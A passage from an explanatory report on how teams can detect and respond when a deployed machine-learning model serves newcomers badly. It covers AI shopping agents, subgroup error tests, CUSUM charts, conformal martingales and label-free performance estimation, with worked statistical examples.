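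Many customers can also share one agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites see the agent but not the person behind it. If one customer places fraudulent orders through a shared agent, a shop that blocks the agent will also block its other users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" can avoid this by letting the site act on a single account behind the agent.

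Identifying the person still does not show what that person agreed to. A customer may have allowed an agent to compare insurance policies but not to buy one. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore recommends checking that the customer's permission covers the exact action and has not expired. Loosemore also notes that some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where a website may not be able to tell them from the customer. A website cannot use signatures to detect an agent that does not declare itself.

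More detailed identification can also reduce people's privacy. After a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why websites want to identify agents and what this means for the people the agents act for. A shop that wants to stop fake agents may need only the operator's signature, but one that wants to recognise a returning customer needs an identifier that could make that customer easier to track.

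### Another interface, or a different kind of user?

One view is that an agent is another way for a person to say what they want. In an example from *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for wireless earbuds under $250 that work with an iPhone, which tells the shop more than a few clicks would. The person is still the one who benefits from the recommendation, even if an agent reads it. Sun likewise treats agents as assistants that act only for their users, and expects entertainment platforms to keep serving people directly because people cannot delegate enjoying a film.

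Both papers nevertheless argue that parts of recommendation systems need rebuilding. Many systems measure success by clicks and viewing time, and use layout and time-limited offers to encourage people to buy. An agent that receives a list of products as data may never see the layout. Sun argues that shops should instead check whether their suggestions meet the agent's stated requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum battery life.

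An agent's choices can also misrepresent its owner's preferences. Sun gives the example of a user who asks for a reliable work laptop. The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore the user's unstated preferences about weight, appearance or brand. A recommender that learned from this purchase would wrongly treat price as the user's main concern.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect delegation to work best when people can state their preferences, the agent can check the result, and mistakes do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, but planning a honeymoon does not. Their paper and Sun's are position papers without experiments, so it is still unclear how closely agents' purchases match what their owners would have chosen. A shop could investigate this by comparing the same customers' orders and returns with and without an agent.

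Even agents that follow their owners' wishes perfectly would not behave like a crowd of separate people. Two companies sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN observed, so an update to one agent could change a large share of agent behaviour almost overnight, much like the browser update at the telecom company. A model that forecasts demand for printer paper could probably still treat an agent's order as the customer's own, but a model that infers interest from how long a visitor looks at a photograph would be measuring how the agent's software works.

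## Why do overall averages miss newcomers?

If a model errs on 5% of incumbents and 30% of newcomers, and newcomers make up 1% of its cases, its overall error rate is 5.25%. A team needs a huge number of labelled cases to notice the problem from this total alone, but very few if it knows who is new.

### Fourteen labelled cases instead of 48,000

Suppose the team tests whether the error rate has risen above 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The usual formula for the number of labelled cases is

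n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.0525, the top of the fraction is about 0.298 and the bottom is 0.00000625, so n is about 48,000. Even this assumes that the team knows the old error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 96,000 cases.

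For newcomers alone, p₁ is 0.30 and the formula gives nine cases. But the formula assumes that the number of errors is normally distributed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that this requires at least five expected errors, and nine cases at a 5% error rate would produce fewer than one on average. Using exact binomial probabilities instead gives 14 cases, with an alarm if the model gets three or more wrong. The alarm would go off 3% of the time if the true error rate is 5%, and 84% of the time if it is 30%.

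A team that records who is new, for example by storing the date each user or hospital joined, and can choose which cases to label needs to label only 14 newcomers' cases. If it labels cases at random instead, it needs to label about 1,400 to find 14 from newcomers. Either way, the newcomers' cases should be a random sample, because labelling only those that led to complaints would exaggerate the error rate.

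With 14 cases, a team can detect a large problem but not measure it precisely. If the model gets four of them wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from 8% to 58%. When labels take months to arrive, even 14 may come too late, so teams also need ways to monitor a model without labels.

### A better average can hide a worse result

Overall error can fall while the model performs badly on newcomers. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of cases and the model's error on them is 30%. If its error on incumbents falls from 5% to 4% as the newcomers arrive, the overall error falls from 5% to 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 30% = 4.26%. Labelling more cases without recording which ones come from newcomers would only make the team more confident that the model had improved.

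Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, took a model that predicts from census data whether people in Nebraska have public health insurance and retrained it for Louisiana. The overall AUROC in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.730, but in one subgroup the retrained model scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing. The interval for that subgroup ran from 0.246 to 0.592, so the model may have been slightly better than guessing there.

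Updating a model based on its average performance can have mixed effects on smaller groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied models that predict complications after surgery, using data from 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They updated each model when its calibration worsened for patients as a whole. Women were not newcomers, since they were in the training data, but their share of operations was small, growing from 7.6% to 11.5% over 11 years. The updates reduced the accuracy gap between men and women for readmission and left it unchanged for pneumonia.

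The gap between groups can be misleading on its own. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed, but only because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same. A team that tracked only the gap would have mistaken this for progress, so it also needs each group's error rate.

### Searching for a harmed subgroup with SHIFT

A team may not know which group to check. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a 2026 literature review, lists subgroup and slice-level detection among the ways to find failures that overall results hide. Singh and colleagues developed one such method, SHIFT, which searches for the affected subgroup instead of requiring a list of subgroups to check. It needs labelled cases from both the old and new settings. The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding and the largest acceptable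 rise in error.

For any subgroup A, SHIFT splits the rise in error into two parts:

rise in A = E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A])

Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for people with given characteristics in the old and new settings. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the people present in each. The first part is concept shift, where the model now errs more often on the same kind of person. The part in brackets is covariate shift, where the subgroup now contains more of the kind of people the model already made more errors on.

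The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the labelled cases into two halves, and use one half to estimate Z₀ and Z₁.
2. Use the same half to find a candidate subgroup. For concept shift, this consists of everyone whose estimated error has risen by more than the acceptable amount.
3. Use the other half to test whether the rise in that subgroup really is too large.
4. If it is, test whether a change in one variable, or a small set of variables, could explain it.

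The last step assumes that a variable explains the decline unless the data contradict this. With few cases, several variables may remain as possible explanations, and a person has to investigate them.

In one simulation, overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point because the harm was confined to about 8% of cases. With 2,000 data points, SHIFT detected the concept shift in only 56% of runs, and two general-purpose tests did worse, at 26% and 6%.

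On real data, the insurance model's accuracy fell by an average of 13.7 percentage points from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, 50.6% of the people in the Louisiana data, for whom it fell by 19.4 points. Demographic variables could explain the decline. Updating the model only for this subgroup, using only those variables, raised the overall AUROC to 0.748, slightly above the 0.730 achieved by retraining the model for everyone.

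In another test, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected this, the decline due to covariate shift was no longer significant. As with the kidney ultrasound images, the apparent difference between patients came partly from how the hospitals prepared the data.

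Both of these subgroups were so large that the average had already fallen noticeably. The test on online comments is closer to the newcomer problem. A model that detects toxic comments was only 1.3 points less accurate on comments mentioning women than on other comments, but SHIFT found evidence of a subgroup in which accuracy dropped by more than 5 points.

In all these experiments, a subgroup had to make up at least 5% of both the old and the new data. Newcomers who make up 1% of current cases would fall below that minimum, and a group absent from the old data could not qualify at any size. Lowering the minimum to 1% would help only with the first problem. Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 cases per subgroup, which at 1% means 10,000 labelled cases each from the old and the new data. SHIFT is therefore better suited to groups that were already present and have grown or changed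 than to true newcomers. For a group with no history, a team can compare the group's error rate with a fixed limit, as in the 14-case test.

### Testing where the errors fall

Dolin and colleagues propose a single test for the whole population that can detect problems affecting only part of it. They label each prediction as correct or incorrect and add this label to the patient's other data. A two-sample test then checks whether the combined records from before and after deployment could have come from the same distribution.

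Suppose a clinic sees 500 younger and 500 older patients, and the model errs on 5% of each group. Later it errs on 1% of the younger patients and 9% of the older ones. The model makes 50 errors in each period, so a test of average accuracy would find no change. But records that combine age group and error do differ between the periods, because 45 of the 50 errors are now among older patients.

One suitable method, the Friedman–Rafsky test, joins similar records by linking all the records into a tree with the shortest possible total length. If the old and new records come from the same distribution, many links will join an old record to a new one. If errors have moved to a different kind of patient, fewer will.

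When used to monitor newcomers, this test also reacts to harmless changes. If many older patients join, the combined records change because the mix of ages has changed, even if the model serves these patients as well as before. An alarm therefore does not show that anyone is being served badly. The test also does not identify the affected group. Dolin and colleagues call it an open problem to find the worst-affected subgroup above a minimum size, and their position paper reports no experiments with the test.

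### Adding up small declines with a CUSUM chart

A test on one batch of cases can miss a decline that would be clear over several batches. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used one to monitor sensitivity, here the share of suspicious or cancerous mammograms that the model flags. For a decline, the formula is

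Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)

where mᵢ is the sensitivity in batch i, μ is its usual average and k is an allowance for small dips. The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it falls below −h. Kundu and colleagues set h at four times the standard deviation of the batches' sensitivity and k at 0.06.

For example, let μ be 0.68 and h be 0.32. If sensitivity drops to 0.50, each batch lowers the sum by 0.12, to −0.12, −0.24 and then −0.36. The third batch triggers an alarm because it takes the sum past −h. If only one batch were bad, the sum would return to zero once sensitivity recovered.

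The researchers simulated 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms. From the 101st batch, they increased the share of one poorly served group by 30 percentage points. When this group was Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the chart detected the drop after one batch and raised one false alarm. When it was patients aged 80 or over, the chart took two batches to detect the drop and raised four false alarms.

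These short delays are weak evidence of how soon a chart would detect a few newcomers. The chart tracked sensitivity for the whole batch rather than for each group, and the share of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander images jumped from under 1% to about 31%. If a new group instead supplied 1% of the positive cases and the model missed every one, overall sensitivity would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, far less than the 6-point allowance.

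A chart can also track the gap between groups. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated a widening gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. They ran the simulation 48 times, across 16 diseases and three artificial populations, with 1,200 patients in each batch. The table compares three values of h, given as multiples of the gap's normal standard deviation.

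| Alarm limit | Changes detected (of 48) | Average delay when detected (batches) | False alarms | Average batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

A stricter limit greatly reduced false alarms but slowed detection. At the middle setting, the average delay was 2.5 batches, so the model had scored about 3,000 patients before the alarm. The averages also exclude changes the chart never detected.

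The results depended heavily on the population. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three artificial populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A hospital that copies its alarm limit from elsewhere may therefore get many more false alarms, or miss more real changes, than the limit's designers did.

### Many groups, many false alarms

Checking groups separately increases the risk of false alarms. If a team tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the results are independent. Repeating the tests every week would produce about 52 false alarms a year even if the model served everyone well.

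The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. In the newcomer example, this raises the number of labelled cases needed per group from 14 to 25. The increase is small because the difference between 5% and 30% is so large. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 300 cases per group instead of about 150.

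Roy and colleagues used a less strict remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if nothing were wrong, from smallest to largest. With 20 groups, it compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075, and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that group and every group ranked before it. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02 and the rest exceed their limits, it flags two groups, whereas Bonferroni flags one.

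Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests week after week, but Dolin and colleagues point to versions designed for a continuing stream of tests. With a CUSUM chart, a team can choose h to give an acceptable average time between false alarms, though 20 charts will still raise more false alarms than one. SHIFT limits the problem by testing the subgroup it has found on cases it didn't use in the search, which leaves only half of the labelled cases for the test.

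### Groups that are too small or unrecorded

No correction can make up for a lack of cases. The breast-imaging data contained 217,672 mammograms, but only 67 positive ones from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. An average batch of 1,000 mammograms contains about 34 positive images, but it would take about 110 batches to collect that many from this group, so a separate chart for it would be very slow. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had only 19 positive images. If the model flagged 13 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 43% to 87%, and it would be wider if several images came from the same patient.

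Even the veterans' data were too sparse for some groups. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients by race. Native American and Alaska Native patients had 11,396 operations over almost ten years, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that would be about three deaths a quarter, too few to show whether the predictions had become less accurate.

With such small numbers, a finding of no significant difference can be falsely reassuring. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect. In their simulated data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any disease, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more.

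Sometimes nobody has recorded the groups. One of the two breast-imaging datasets does not include race, so Kundu and colleagues could not compare racial groups in it. The chart by Roy and colleagues depends on such details, which they warn are often missing or poorly coded in real health records. SHIFT can work without them by forming subgroups from the model's inputs, but it may then miss a group that those inputs do not distinguish. The test by Dolin and colleagues can include details that the model does not use, if somebody has collected them.

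Newcomer status is often easier to record than race or income, and a joining date reveals less about a person. The record can be useful even with some mistakes. If a fifth of the users marked as new were incumbents with second accounts, the error rate in the marked group would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%, still five times the incumbents' rate. But a joining date identifies only new accounts, so it would miss an existing customer who had started sending an AI agent in their place, or a hospital already using the model that had begun to treat a different kind of patient.

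## How can a monitor raise an alarm before the right answers are known?

Fourteen labelled cases can reveal a large problem with newcomers, but a team may have none when the newcomers arrive. Some labels take time. For example, nobody can confirm a prediction that an employee will stay for 90 days until the 90 days are over. Other labels cost money. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) gives the example of a social media platform that needs a human moderator to review a post to determine whether the model was right to ban its author. Sometimes the decision itself prevents the team from ever getting a label, as when a bank refuses a loan and so does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

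Label delays affect newcomers most. If labels take three months to arrive, a team has none from a new hospital until then, while labels from existing hospitals keep arriving. The new hospital's inputs and the model's outputs are available immediately, so most early-warning monitors rely on those.

### Comparing new cases with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how a single number, such as a patient's age or the model's confidence in its answer, is distributed in old and new cases. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each group at or below that value, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares. If 20% of old cases and 40% of new ones have a confidence below 0.9, the gap is at least 0.20. With 75 cases in each group, the gap has to exceed about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 200 in each group, 0.14 is enough. *Distribution Shift Detection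 in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that two monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, also generally detected more shifts when each batch contained more images.

The true gap cannot exceed the newcomers' share of cases, even if their values are completely unlike the incumbents'. If newcomers make up 10% of cases, the gap is at most 0.10, which is significant only with about 370 cases in each sample. At 1%, even the largest possible gap requires about 37,000 cases in each sample to be significant.

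Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many inputs at once. It uses a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical cases and is close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. It is close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution. To find out how large MMD² could be by chance, analysts pool the cases, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate it for each split.

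A test on many inputs may have too few cases to detect every change, as Ginart and colleagues note. A common alternative is to test the model's outputs, as the monitor at the Toronto hospitals did. Guan and colleagues list several outputs worth tracking, including the model's confidence, how often it predicts each class, and the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Output tests ignore input changes that don't affect the model's predictions, but they also miss newcomers for whom the model is wrong while its outputs look normal.

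### Different does not mean badly served

Like the test by Dolin and colleagues, these tests can raise an alarm about newcomers who get good predictions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Only one distortion, moving the digits, consistently raised the error by more than the 10 points they had chosen to tolerate, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. A team alerted to every visible difference would have investigated several changes that did little harm.

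*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measured this problem for a type of model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. A test that used no labels raised false alarms on harmless shifts 50% of the time on average. The researchers then also required a fall in the model's confidence before raising an alarm. This reduced false alarms to 17%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The added condition can only remove alarms, so it cannot help when the model is confidently wrong about newcomers.

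### Betting that something has changed

Repeating an ordinary test also increases the risk of false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate soon exceeds that rate if a team recalculates it as data arrive. Conformal test martingales avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings:

1. Give each case a score for how unusual it is, such as the model's uncertainty about it.
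2. Rank the new score among the past ones. The p-value is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as unusual. If four of 99 past scores are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 5/100 = 0.05. Random choices break any ties.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and bet that p-values will be small. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(1 − 2p), where λ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1.
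4. Carry the wealth forward from case to case, and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α.

If nothing has changed, a new case is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of one another, as *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) explains. The average of 1 − 2p is zero, so the bet is fair.

Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/α to at most α. Suppose the alarm level is 20 and the gambler stops on reaching it. If this happened more than one time in 20, the gambler's average wealth would exceed the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit therefore holds for the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks it.

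Suppose newcomers are unusual enough to have p-values near 0.05. If every case is a newcomer and λ is 0.8, each case multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The wealth is about 15 after five cases and 26 after six, so the sixth case triggers the alarm.

If only one case in ten is new, the same bet shrinks the wealth by about 7% per case in the long run. The bet has no advantage on the other nine cases, and alternating gains and losses reduce the wealth, since a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves only 75% of it. With a more cautious λ of 0.1, the wealth grows by about 0.7% per case and reaches 20 after roughly 420 cases. Even the best fixed λ, about 0.24, needs around 280.

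A team that knows who joined recently can put newcomers in a separate stream and rank their scores against those of incumbents. An alarm on that stream needs six newcomers, who will arrive within about 60 cases if newcomers make up 10% of the total, or about 600 if they make up 1%. At 1%, the best fixed bet on the mixed stream would need about 25,000 cases. With ten separate streams, the team can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the alarm level from 20 to 200, which increases the number of newcomers each stream needs only from six to ten.

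How well the bet works still depends on the score. If the score is the model's confidence, and some newcomers get very high values and others very low ones, the average p-value may stay at 0.5 and the bet earns nothing. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) therefore split the wealth between a bet on the direction of the change and a bet on how far scores lie from the middle. The combination detected symmetric changes that an earlier method almost never found in the time available.

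### Newcomers who come to look normal

Standard conformal martingales add each new score to the pool used to rank later scores. After a change, newcomers' scores fill the pool, and newcomers begin to look ordinary. Researchers call this test-time contamination.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives a formula that splits each p-value into a part from cases before the change and a part from cases after it. Suppose the pool holds 100 incumbents and every case from then on is a newcomer. The first newcomer is more unusual than 95% of the incumbents, so its p-value is about 0.05. After 100 newcomers, the next one is just as unusual among incumbents but typically falls in the middle of the other newcomers, so its p-value is about (100 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.5)/200 = 0.275. With 10,000 incumbents in the pool, it would be about 0.054. Newcomers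 therefore contaminate the pool most in young products, which have few incumbents.

In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a change in the mix of classes reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Conformal martingales could not detect the change when it was present from the first case, because they had no normal cases to compare it with. When 100 normal cases came first, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it.

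*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) prevents contamination by ranking every new score against a fixed set of reference data. But a fixed set may be slightly unrepresentative by chance. Ordinary cases would then have p-values a little too low on average, and a gambler betting that the data had changed could eventually win enough to raise a false alarm. The method therefore reduces each bet's payoff by enough to cover the likely error in the reference set.

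Allowing for error in the reference set makes small groups much harder to detect. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence in the set, a bet gains on average only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.043. If a tenth of cases come from newcomers with p-values of 0.05, the difference is 0.045, which is barely enough. If only 1% do, the difference is 0.0045, and detecting it would require more than 90,000 reference cases, no matter how long the monitor runs. If newcomers are monitored in a separate stream, the difference is 0.45.

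Kuang and Xia avoid this penalty by calculating the exact odds of where the next case's score will land. The reference scores divide the scale into slots, and a slot that has already received many new cases is probably wide, so the next case is more likely to land there too. The gambler profits only by beating these updated odds. But Kuang and Xia also prove that having a fixed number of reference cases limits how reliably any method with this kind of guarantee can detect a change.

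A monitor may also react slowly after a long quiet period, because taxed bets lose money while nothing is happening. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each holds cash until its turn. The shares add up to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. The gambler who starts after 8,000 quiet cases has only about a millionth of the wealth, but winnings multiply quickly. In the example where everyone is new, this gambler would need roughly 30 cases to trigger the alarm instead of six, ignoring the tax.

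Liu and colleagues tested the method on the entropy of an image classifier's predictions, which requires no labels. They showed the classifier up to 8,000 clean photographs, then photographs with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as a faulty camera might produce. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean ones before the change, the method took a median of 51 images after the change to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the method by Shaer and colleagues. Both kept false alarms below 5%. Every image after the change was corrupted, so the test is more like switching on the model at a new hospital with its own monitor than like a few newcomers joining a large service.

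### WATCH tries to adapt before it raises an alarm

A fixed reference set prevents contamination, but the monitor still raises alarms about harmless newcomers. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm when it cannot adapt. In the paper's example of a sepsis model, the monitor should not raise an alarm about an influx of young adults, who are well represented in the old data and easier to predict. It should raise one if patients are much older than those in the old data, or if a new infection is unusually severe in children.

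WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and when its wealth passes a set level, WATCH starts to reweight the old cases to match the current mix. The main martingale scores each case by the distance between the prediction and the correct answer, so it needs labels. It computes a p-value for each new error by ranking it among the reweighted old ones. If only the mix has changed and the weights are accurate, the p-values stay uniform and the main martingale's wealth does not grow. Its wealth can grow if the same inputs now have different answers, or if the old data contain too few cases like the new ones. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests concept shift. If the input martingale has also risen, the likely cause is an input change too extreme for reweighting.

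Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with an ordinary conformal martingale on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey, introducing a mild shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. They also brightened some of the photographs given to an image classifier. With the mildest brightening and more than half the images clean, the ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm and WATCH did not. With the strongest brightening and only 30% of the images clean, both raised alarms.

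They then changed the relation between inputs and answers and counted the cases until each method raised an alarm. The table compares WATCH with an ordinary conformal martingale and with the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the error itself. Each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
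| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The ordinary martingale raised alarms as quickly as WATCH, so the speed comes from betting on ranks, while reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms. The delays are counted in labelled cases, so if labels take three months to arrive, the main alarm comes at least three months late. Newcomers may also get less useful predictions even when WATCH raises no alarm. It monitors whether prediction intervals contain the right answer often enough, and they may do so only because they have become wider.

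### Estimating the error without labels

Some methods estimate the model's error rate from unlabelled cases. The simplest uses the model's confidence. If a calibrated model has an average confidence of 92% on newcomers' cases, it should be wrong on about 8% of them. But models are often overconfident, especially when some classes are much rarer than others. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the confidence separately for each class before calculating the estimate.

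*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that shifts in the data amplify the biases in a model's own outputs. Its method combines those outputs with the predictions of an outside foundation model, a large model trained for many purposes. It then measures how closely the original model agrees with the combination. This helps only if the outside model handles the newcomers better than the original does.

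A monitor can also reweight the errors on old cases, as described earlier. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) allows the outcome and a few inputs to change together. In its example, customers become more likely to leave a company in some US states and less likely in others, but customers who share a state and an outcome otherwise look the same as before. On real shifts, its method reduced the error of the performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

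A further option, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) attributes to Amoukou and colleagues, is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Each of these methods can fail for a different kind of newcomer:

| Basis of the estimate | Assumption | A newcomer who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | Confidence stays calibrated | A patient group about which the model is overconfident |
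| Reweighted old errors | The same input has the same correct answer | A user who wants newsletters that others consider spam |
| A few changed inputs and the outcome | Given these, the other inputs look the same | A hospital with different patients, equipment and records |
| A second model that predicts errors | Errors still follow the patterns it learned | A language community whose errors are of a new kind |

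However refined, a monitor that works without the right answers needs an assumption. In the earlier spam example, the filter misclassified 20% of the mail of a new user who wanted newsletters. Suppose a second new user receives the same mail but agrees with existing users about what spam is, so the filter makes no mistakes. A monitor that uses only the inputs and the filter's outputs has identical data for both users, because the outputs depend only on the inputs, so it must raise an alarm equally often for both. If it raises a false alarm for 5% of the users who agree with the filter, it will detect the problem for only 5% of those who want newsletters.

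Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that error estimates can be arbitrarily wrong when nothing limits the shift. Concept shift often comes with a change in the inputs, which a monitor may detect. But the monitor would raise the same alarm if the inputs had changed and the correct answers had not.

### Tracking a stated limit on error

With some labels, a team can monitor harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

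lower bound on current error > upper bound on old error + tolerance

The lower bound stays valid no matter how often the team recalculates it. The method makes no assumption about the type of shift, and labels may arrive late or for only some cases. But it requires independent cases and a limit on how bad a single error can be. Without that limit, one extremely bad error could outweigh any number of observed ones.

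When the data keep changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 1,000 cases and the monitor tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. If all later cases are newcomers, with an error rate of 30%, the running average takes 250 more cases to reach 10%, even before any allowance for chance. After 10,000 cases at 5%, it would take 2,500. A separate record that begins when the newcomers join avoids this delay.

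Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet on the errors themselves. After each case, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(loss − limit)

where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. With a limit of 10% and λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. For newcomers with a 30% error rate, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 labelled cases. If the team instead monitors everyone together and the overall error is 5.25%, the wealth shrinks and there is no alarm, because the average is within the limit.

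This method also allows any kind of shift, but it assumes that a label follows each decision. Timans and colleagues run a separate bet for each possible threshold and discard a threshold when its bet's wealth passes the alarm level. A team could then look for a remaining threshold that still suits newcomers. If none remain, the model itself needs updating. The limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so a team that keeps switching between thresholds loses the guarantee.

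A monitor can estimate the error rate with fewer real labels if it also uses predicted ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label the unlabelled cases, then uses real labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the predicted labels imply an error rate of 20% on 1,000 newcomers' cases. On 50 other cases from newcomers, which have real labels, the true error rate is 30%, while the predicted labels imply 22%. The corrected estimate is 20% + (30% − 22%) = 28%. Poor predicted labels don't bias the result, but they do little to reduce the number of real labels needed. The method needs some real labels in every period, from cases representative of the unlabelled ones.

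Ginart and colleagues' method requests more labels from experts when an alarm indicates that the inputs look unusual, but it also sets a maximum time between requests. They tested it on eight data streams, including one in which more and more people wore masks in front of a facial recognition system. It gave a better overall balance between labelling effort and accurate monitoring than requesting labels on a fixed schedule or only after an alarm. A monitor that requests labels only when inputs look unusual would never request one from the user who wants newsletters, but regular checks of newcomers' cases would eventually include that user.

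## What can be done once newcomers have arrived?

A team that finds its model performs badly on newcomers can respond in five main ways. The table lists them roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. The label counts are only a guide, because they depend on how rare the outcome is and how far off the model is.

| Response | Labels needed from newcomers | What it can repair |
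|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | None to fix the number of alerts; about 50 positive cases to fix the sensitivity | Scores that have moved up or down while the ranking still holds |
| Recalibrate | None if the new prevalence is known; otherwise about 50 to 500 | Prevalence shift, and risks that are generally too high, too low or too extreme |
| Abstain and pass the case to a person | None to start; some to check the answers that remain | Any shift that lowers the model's confidence |
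| Fine-tune on newcomers' data | Tens to thousands | Covariate shift and concept shift |
| Retrain on everyone | Similar numbers, plus the old data | Covariate shift, and concept shift if the inputs show who is new |

### Resetting the threshold

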